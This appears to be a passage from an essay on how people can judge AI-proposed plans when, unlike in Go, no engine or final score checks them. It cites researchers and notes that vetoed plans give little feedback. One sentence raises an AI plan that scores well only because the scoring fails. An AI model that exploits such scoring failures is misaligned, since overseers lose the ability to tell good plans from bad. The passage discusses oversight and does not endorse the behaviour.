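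Someone has to know which of those 40 moves are good. In Go, a strong engine can evaluate them, and the final score shows who won. Many real tasks have no such check. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when people can't understand a plan that scores well, it may be a good plan nobody had discovered or a bad one in a situation where the scoring fails, and people can't always tell which. Dharna and colleagues likewise want rigorous verification and human judgement before anyone relies on an AI's surprising solutions.

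Feedback on vetoes is even scarcer. A Go player can replay a game with the move they rejected and see how it would have turned out, but a manager who turns down an AI's plan for a company usually can't, and so may keep rejecting good plans without ever learning of the mistake.
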